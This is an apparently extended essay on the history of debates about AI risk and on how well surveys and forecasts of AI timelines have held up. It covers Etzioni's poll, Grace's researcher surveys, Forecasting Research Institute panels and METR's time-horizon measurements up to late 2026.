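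Ng saw no realistic path from existing software to a machine that turned evil, and said most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentient machines. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because machine translation systems had processed nearly all the texts that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. Asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, he did not answer directly.

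He was right that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do, and that is still true. But machines have learned to translate well anyway, because enough data and computing power can make up for inefficient learning. In September 2016 Google began translating Chinese into English with a neural network that made far fewer mistakes than the old system, and large language models have since improved on it.

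Ng's remarks about evil and sentience also missed the danger that Wiener and Russell had described, which requires neither. Overpopulation on Mars would come with years of warning, because settlers could count the inhabitants and stop new arrivals, but anyone who fears an intelligence explosion expects much less warning. Ng had a better point when he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." This was a fair objection to most of the earlier warnings, from I. J. Good's onward. It is weaker against the agenda of Russell and colleagues, because some of the problems it listed, like the vacuum cleaner's, could occur in machines people were already building.

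### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". He had reason to think such machines were far off. In a contest his institute had just run, no program scored above 60% on a multiple-choice science test for 13- and 14-year-olds.

In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for sustained contributions to the field. The survey gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 who replied.

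| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a heading that said few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked the experts whether AI was a threat, but had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and therefore as no danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so the article counted him as unworried. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might well come later than most experts expected. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, climate change could be dismissed too.

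Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not show what Etzioni claimed. It was also a weak measure of timelines, because a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen "more than 25 years", as would a fellow who expected it in a thousand years. But the poll gave respondents no way to say they were unsure, so Dafoe and Russell also overstated its results when they suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

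Bostrom's own survey asked about harm, and Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. These answers are better evidence of what researchers feared, although "bad on balance" includes outcomes far less severe than extinction.

In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but defended the value of his data. The poll's predictions for the period up to March 2026 have held up, since no machine had met Bostrom's definition by then. Etzioni's evidence about existing programs went out of date much sooner, in 2019, when his own institute's program scored over 90% on a similar science test.

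Etzioni later named signs that human-level AI was close, which Yudkowsky had found other experts reluctant to do. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on an online forum, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited tests of conversation, including puzzles like the one about Styrofoam. Selman had taken the Styrofoam sentence from Etzioni, so a believer in rapid progress and a sceptic had chosen the same kind of test. Machines have since passed it, but most cars still have human drivers.

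### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz's views had changed less than Selman's. In early 2014 he proposed that Stanford run a hundred-year study of AI, with a report every five years. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed loss of control among eighteen topics and asked what research would help people understand it. But he said that delays in putting useful AI to work were already causing deaths, and he expected these delays to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised. He also worried that anxiety about losing control might slow or shut down valuable research.

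Seventeen people wrote the first report, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). They included Etzioni, but also at least three people who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, so the sceptics and the worried were not separate camps. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future, and that every application was specialised and typically took years of research. The panel also warned that fear and suspicion could hinder work on safety by slowing AI or driving it underground.

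Almost everyone at the Puerto Rico conference could have accepted that finding, since people who wanted safety research mostly did not claim that the danger was imminent. The panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that it was surprising to see AI researchers themselves call such AI impossible. The panel had said "probably", and it may have had film robots in mind. Still, doubting that something is possible is a much stronger position than doubting that it will happen by 2030, and much harder to support with a survey of current products.

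So far, the panel has expected too much of physical machines and too little of software. It predicted that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace and traffic jams would become obsolete, but only four years remain for that to happen. It also argued that each application needed years of specialised research, but this proved wrong within about six years, when single language models could write, translate and program.

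The study's third report came out in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, it finds that making models ever larger is reaching its limits. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), by contrast, describes AI as a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

### The 2017 principles and their critics

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, which led to 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues. One principle was that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Eight years earlier, some of the field's leaders had met in the same place and suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Thousands of people signed the principles,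 but the wording committed them to very little. A developer who wanted to follow the one on advanced AI would have to decide alone how much care was commensurate, whereas the geneticists' rules of 1975 specified which experiments needed an air lock.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 2017 process repeated the faults of the 1975 one. The organisers again invited a small group of experts, who wrote the principles and then presented them to the public, which had no say in what the meeting discussed. Well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan also accuse the institute of promoting "longtermism", the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a main concern today, and of drawing attention away from present harms such as surveillance, discrimination and the power of large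 companies.

They think the 2017 AI meeting was worse in one respect than the 1975 meeting it was modelled on. Many of the people behind it had money at stake in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the earlier meeting. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach. A meeting in 2000 that included many of the original organisers had concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, because opinions had become polarised and commercial interests too strong.

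The complaint about present harms is the weakest part of Blue and Hogan's case. They themselves say that the principles cover personal data and the sharing of AI's benefits, and the 2015 research agenda had started with jobs, privacy and weapons. The 2017 meeting was also broader than the 1975 one, where the organisers ruled out any discussion of military uses. Blue and Hogan's criticism of who was invited and what they stood to gain is stronger. A company that signs a vague principle can claim to be responsible without changing its plans, and may hope to put off laws that would force it to change them. But by 2017 many of the people best able to build advanced AI worked for companies, and academics meeting without those companies could not have made promises on their behalf.

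## Surveys of AI researchers and collections of their predictions

People who distrust forecasts of human-level AI often say it has been twenty years away since the field began. If they are right, another twenty-year forecast is better evidence of forecasters' habits than of anything about AI. Researchers have checked the claim by collecting published predictions and surveying experts.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

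Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as the work of journalists, writers and other amateurs.

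The most common predicted wait was 16 to 25 years, given in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. This partly supports the saying, but about two thirds of the expert predictions gave a different wait, and the experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's date of death for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of that date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which covers a revised version of the collection, gives further evidence against the theory. If the theory were true, younger people would predict longer waits than older people, but age and predicted wait were almost exactly uncorrelated.

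Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and amateurs predicted similar waits for human-level AI, and these were also similar to the waits in the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this, because people get good at a kind of judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI don't get that feedback. They added that people can estimate fairly well how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Forecasts based on computing power assume that AI requires only hard work, usually without showing that it needs no new ideas.

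The comparison with failed predictions is the weakest part of their case. AI Impacts pointed out that short predictions fail first, so if the failed predictions look like the whole collection, recent forecasters must have predicted shorter waits than earlier ones did. It then compared old and new predictions directly and found that those made before and after 2000 had very similar waits. All six made before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But six is a small sample, and the 67 researchers in Michie's 1972 poll had given a median of 50 years, so the early researchers who published predictions were probably the optimists.

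Forecasters could keep predicting the same wait without ignoring the evidence, as AI Impacts briefly acknowledges. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI depends on a discovery with a 3% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 23 years. If ten years pass without the discovery and nothing else changes, that person should still say 23 years. This defence doesn't apply to anyone who expects steady progress toward a known target, because their predicted wait should get shorter each year.

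Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the version of the collection he used, or about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviewees included AI researchers, but also a historian, a neurobiologist and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, for instance in machine learning, would have found different forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec did publish their dates, but a graph of such dates shows what a few circles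 of people thought and is poor evidence about the field.

### The surveys

Surveys avoid some of this bias. AI Impacts found ten conducted between 2005 and the mid-2010s, with median predicted dates mostly twenty to forty years away.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions" as well as a typical person, according to the blog Slate Star Codex, which compared their results with later ones. The median date was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents gave very late dates. Many respondents came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, whose attendees were likely to take the idea seriously. The survey also included 29 of the most cited AI researchers, whose median date was 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline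 predictions*.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led a series of larger surveys with nearly identical questions. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six conferences and journals and paid each respondent $50. The table gives the year when the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
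|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys contradict the saying that AI is always twenty years away. If it were true, the predicted dates would move a year later with every year that passed. The date for tasks barely changed for six years and then moved 13 years earlier, so the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The date for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI. The surveys therefore don't show that researchers had a stable opinion.

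The 13-year change came in the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents from the original two conferences had much the same opinions as those from the new ones, so adding conferences did not cause the change. Forecasts for particular abilities hardly moved. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected date became one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected 15 of 18 tasks to take longer, yet they expected HLMI sooner. This would make no sense if they had built their HLMI forecast from forecasts of its parts, so they more likely answered from a general impression of how the field was going.

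Grace carried out a fourth survey in 2024. She was still promising the results "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written around October 2025, when the full paper on the 2023 survey appeared. She had released only a few results, about how people responded to the invitation. The dates from the 2023 survey predate about three years of rapid progress. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

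### From individual answers to one date

These dates are calculated from all the responses combined and are not a typical respondent's answer. In 2023, the researchers asked half the respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person's answers therefore gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to these points to get a probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year when the average reached 50%.

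An invented example with three respondents shows the method and what depends on it.

| Chance of HLMI by | Respondent A | Respondent B | Respondent C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 2050 | 100% | 50% | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 2080 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The mean and median forecasts match for 2050 but differ for earlier and later years. One confident optimist raises the mean for 2035, and one confident sceptic lowers it for 2080. The mean can therefore give HLMI a 30% chance by 2035 even when two of the three respondents think that very unlikely. Adamczewski (2024) found the same pattern in real data when he recalculated the 2023 results in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

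Averaging people's dates instead would be much worse, because the researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years. A few such answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years.

A fairly small increase in people's probabilities also brings the 50% date forward by many years, because the combined forecast rises so slowly. By Adamczewski's figures, the forecast for tasks reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. This may be part of the reason the 50% date moved 13 years while the dates for single tasks moved only one.

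Adamczewski preferred to use medians and combine the answers about tasks and occupations. His forecast gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had found that people quoted the date for tasks far more often than the much later one for occupations, and a combined figure would stop them from choosing between the two. He admitted having very little confidence that medians were better than means. It's also unclear why anyone should believe the 2073 date, since it is a compromise between two answers that should have been nearly equal by respondents' own logic. His other proposal, to publish the range of opinion alongside the date, is easier to defend. A quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

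He also raised a smaller technical problem. The original curves had only two adjustable numbers, so most could not pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. More flexible curves fixed this but changed the combined forecast very little.

### What the wording changes

Respondents asked to name a year gave earlier forecasts than those asked to name a probability. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years for those naming a year and within 34 years for those naming a probability. The survey team did not know which way of asking was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

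The gap between tasks and occupations has been more than sixty years in all three surveys. In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggested several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. From testing the questions beforehand, the researchers also suspected that some respondents thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or imagined employers having to adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

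Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical jobs. Respondents in 2016 had also predicted a later date for AI research than for any other job on the list. Slate Star Codex suggested that this was because researchers know every difficulty of their own work but picture other people's work in much less detail. If so, the dates for other jobs are probably too early, or the date for their own is too late.

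Wording can matter even more for very small chances. In a study published in 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. Other graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

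Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something as small as one in a million. She argues that a person with that figure in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many of her respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere and the ones near 5% were not. Respondents who had thought most about the subject should have been the hardest to mislead, and they gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good reasons to think that the researchers meant roughly what they wrote. But nobody has tried the "1 in X" version of the question on them, and until someone does, a difference between 2% and 5% in such surveys deserves little weight.

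### Danger beside pace

In every survey Grace has reported, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

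In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Between 2016 and 2023, the median probability given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted AI safety research given higher priority rose from 49% to 70%.

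The 5% figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. In 2019 another team surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the two conferences Grace used in 2016 and 2022, and the median for the same outcome was 2%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average probability of an existential catastrophe was 18% across all respondents but 8% among the most cited researchers. Grace also concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and three further questions asked about extinction together with a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

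More respondents worried about dangers that don't require anything close to HLMI. Over the next thirty years, 86% thought false information, such as faked video, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people and for dangerous groups using it to make things like engineered viruses. The question did not separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be. On another question, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Presumably many of them were thinking of the public's fears and considered their own better founded.

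### The 85% who did not reply

Critics of the surveys have suggested that researchers worried about extinction were more likely to take part. In 2023, 85% of the people the team contacted at working addresses did not reply, so a strong bias could change the results completely.

Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people left in annoyance when they found out. She calculated that even if all the missing answers at these later stages had come from the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. Respondents can appear to have skipped questions that they were never asked, because the team randomly assigned most questions to only some of them. Everyone who finished had answered two questions about extinction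 or a similar outcome.

Some groups did reply less often than others. Women took part about two thirds as often as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had done their first degree in Asia also replied less often. They tended to expect HLMI earlier and to give higher risks, so the results might have been more alarming if they had replied as often as everyone else. In 2024 Grace let people who declined explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as helping people who campaign to slow AI down.

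Her best evidence is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given less than moderate thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. A campaign by worried researchers to fill in the survey could not have caused that. But the figure is also less informative, because many of these respondents had at most talked about the question a few times. It shows that AI researchers in general do not dismiss the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

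Critics have also objected to the funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answered that she had little reason to please anyone because funding for such work was easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some for the donors' sake.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, answer the same questions. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded. In the spring of 2026, it repeated a question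 from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank with the greatest technologies of a century, such as electricity, had risen from 38% to 53%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI that its panel made in April and May 2026. Members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition required a commercial system that could beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If the panel did come to agree, experts expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also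 gave 80%, but expected it in 2047.

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. They gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and about half of that chance falls by 2050. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

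Asking people to predict the panel's opinion can cause confusion. In an earlier round, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a member who was sure progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report in late 2025.

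In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the harm AI might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event by the end of 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panel members thought such an event would most likely come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period.

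| Median expert's chance of the larger catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Here faster progress makes the catastrophe about five times as likely over the century. Hopeful and worried members alike wrote that fast progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one happened.

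### Who is asked

Survey results depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risks asked the leaders and thinkers attending for their forecasts. The 59 who let the organisers share their answers gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and a median 25% chance that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100. People who doubt that these risks are serious seldom attend such a summit, and one researcher complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already held similar views.

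| Respondents | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2047, if before 2100 |
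| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones | 2033 |

The safety leaders' date was 17 years earlier than the panel's, and the difference in definitions does not explain the gap. The safety leaders' definition included physical work, which several of them said had made their dates later. It also required fewer occupations, but hardly few enough to account for 17 years. Within the group, earlier dates were only weakly associated with higher estimates of risk (a correlation of −0.25). The safety leaders agreed that AI is coming soon but disagreed about how dangerous it will be.

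Superforecasters have been less worried than AI experts on some questions and slightly more worried on others. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%. In 2026 the superforecasters on the panel expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did and thought a major harm event slightly more likely. They may doubt that even a very harmful technology could kill everyone.

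In 2025 the AAAI, which had organized the 2009 panel at Asilomar, surveyed people in the field about its methods and goals. Of the 475 who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This suggests that many researchers then thought a necessary idea was still missing, though they could still have expected AGI early if they expected new methods soon.

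## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Nobody yet knows whether 2047 or 2116 was the better forecast for human-level AI. But forecasters have also made predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as AI companies' revenue and AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Since 2021, they have underestimated these results more often than they have overestimated them, whereas Simon overestimated progress in the 1950s.

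### Contests in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his colleagues offered prizes for forecasting AI's scores on several benchmarks. The best published score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was then about 7%. The forecasters' combined prediction for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a third test, which measured how well programs recognised images altered to fool them.

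The MATH result depended on when one company published. Google announced the model that scored 50.3% at the end of June. If it had waited until July, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Either way, their forecast was a poor guide to what AI could do, because the model already existed.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and experts about disasters over the coming century, along with some short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of understanding long passages. The superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems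 reached that standard in July 2025.

### The milestones of 2016

In a 2016 survey, Grace asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones as well as HLMI. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found six too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside the range of dates that researchers were 90% sure of.

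When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than researchers expected and none came later. At least three of the nine had already happened before researchers made their forecasts. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Reached |
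|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Alexander suspects that in both 2016 and 2022 researchers predicted AI would manage tasks that sounded easy in about three years, tasks that sounded harder in five to ten, and the hardest in about fifty. In 2016 the middle group was five to ten years away, but by 2022 some of those tasks were months away. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Their record also looks worse now than it did in 2023, because AI has been proving important theorems forty years earlier than they predicted.

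### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the group AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would change by the end of that year. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped score the answers. The forecasters were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| What they forecast | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
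| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
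| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. Many got Cybench wrong because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone. They were working from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains part of the error. But many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew to nearly five times its starting level.

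People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A person can expect high scores and still give a late date for HLMI if they think the tests leave out most of what HLMI would need.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are commonly scored by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. These three forecasts score 0.258, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are far too few to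 conclude much from, but people who can predict test scores may not be able to predict dangers.

### Eighteen days in spring 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and rates each by how long it takes a human expert. Agents generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to an agent's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon, the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of fifteen hours might have an 80% horizon of only three hours.

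On 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey asking its panel how long the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, the record had to double about once every seven months, roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025. But recent models had been improving faster. If the record doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours.

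On 8 May, three days before the three-week survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December. The experts' median forecast was 18 minutes above the new record, but it would also be too low if the record rose by more than a tenth in the next seven months.

The record has almost certainly risen much further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, so the figure can't be compared directly with the panel's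 forecasts. If the 80% time horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it is now more than ten hours, about three times what the experts expected. By the same projection, it passed eight hours in October. The median expert had expected that by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who worked at METR, was also too cautious. In January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March it was about twelve, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The March estimate was very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only guessed how long many of them would take a person.

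Two reanalyses show which parts of METR's results are reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the May record might have been anything from about 80 minutes to seven hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent doublings are thus more impressive than some of the earlier ones, and a steady doubling time doesn't show steady improvement.

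### Who missed, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, and that AI experts had done better but had also expected too little progress.

| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
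|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
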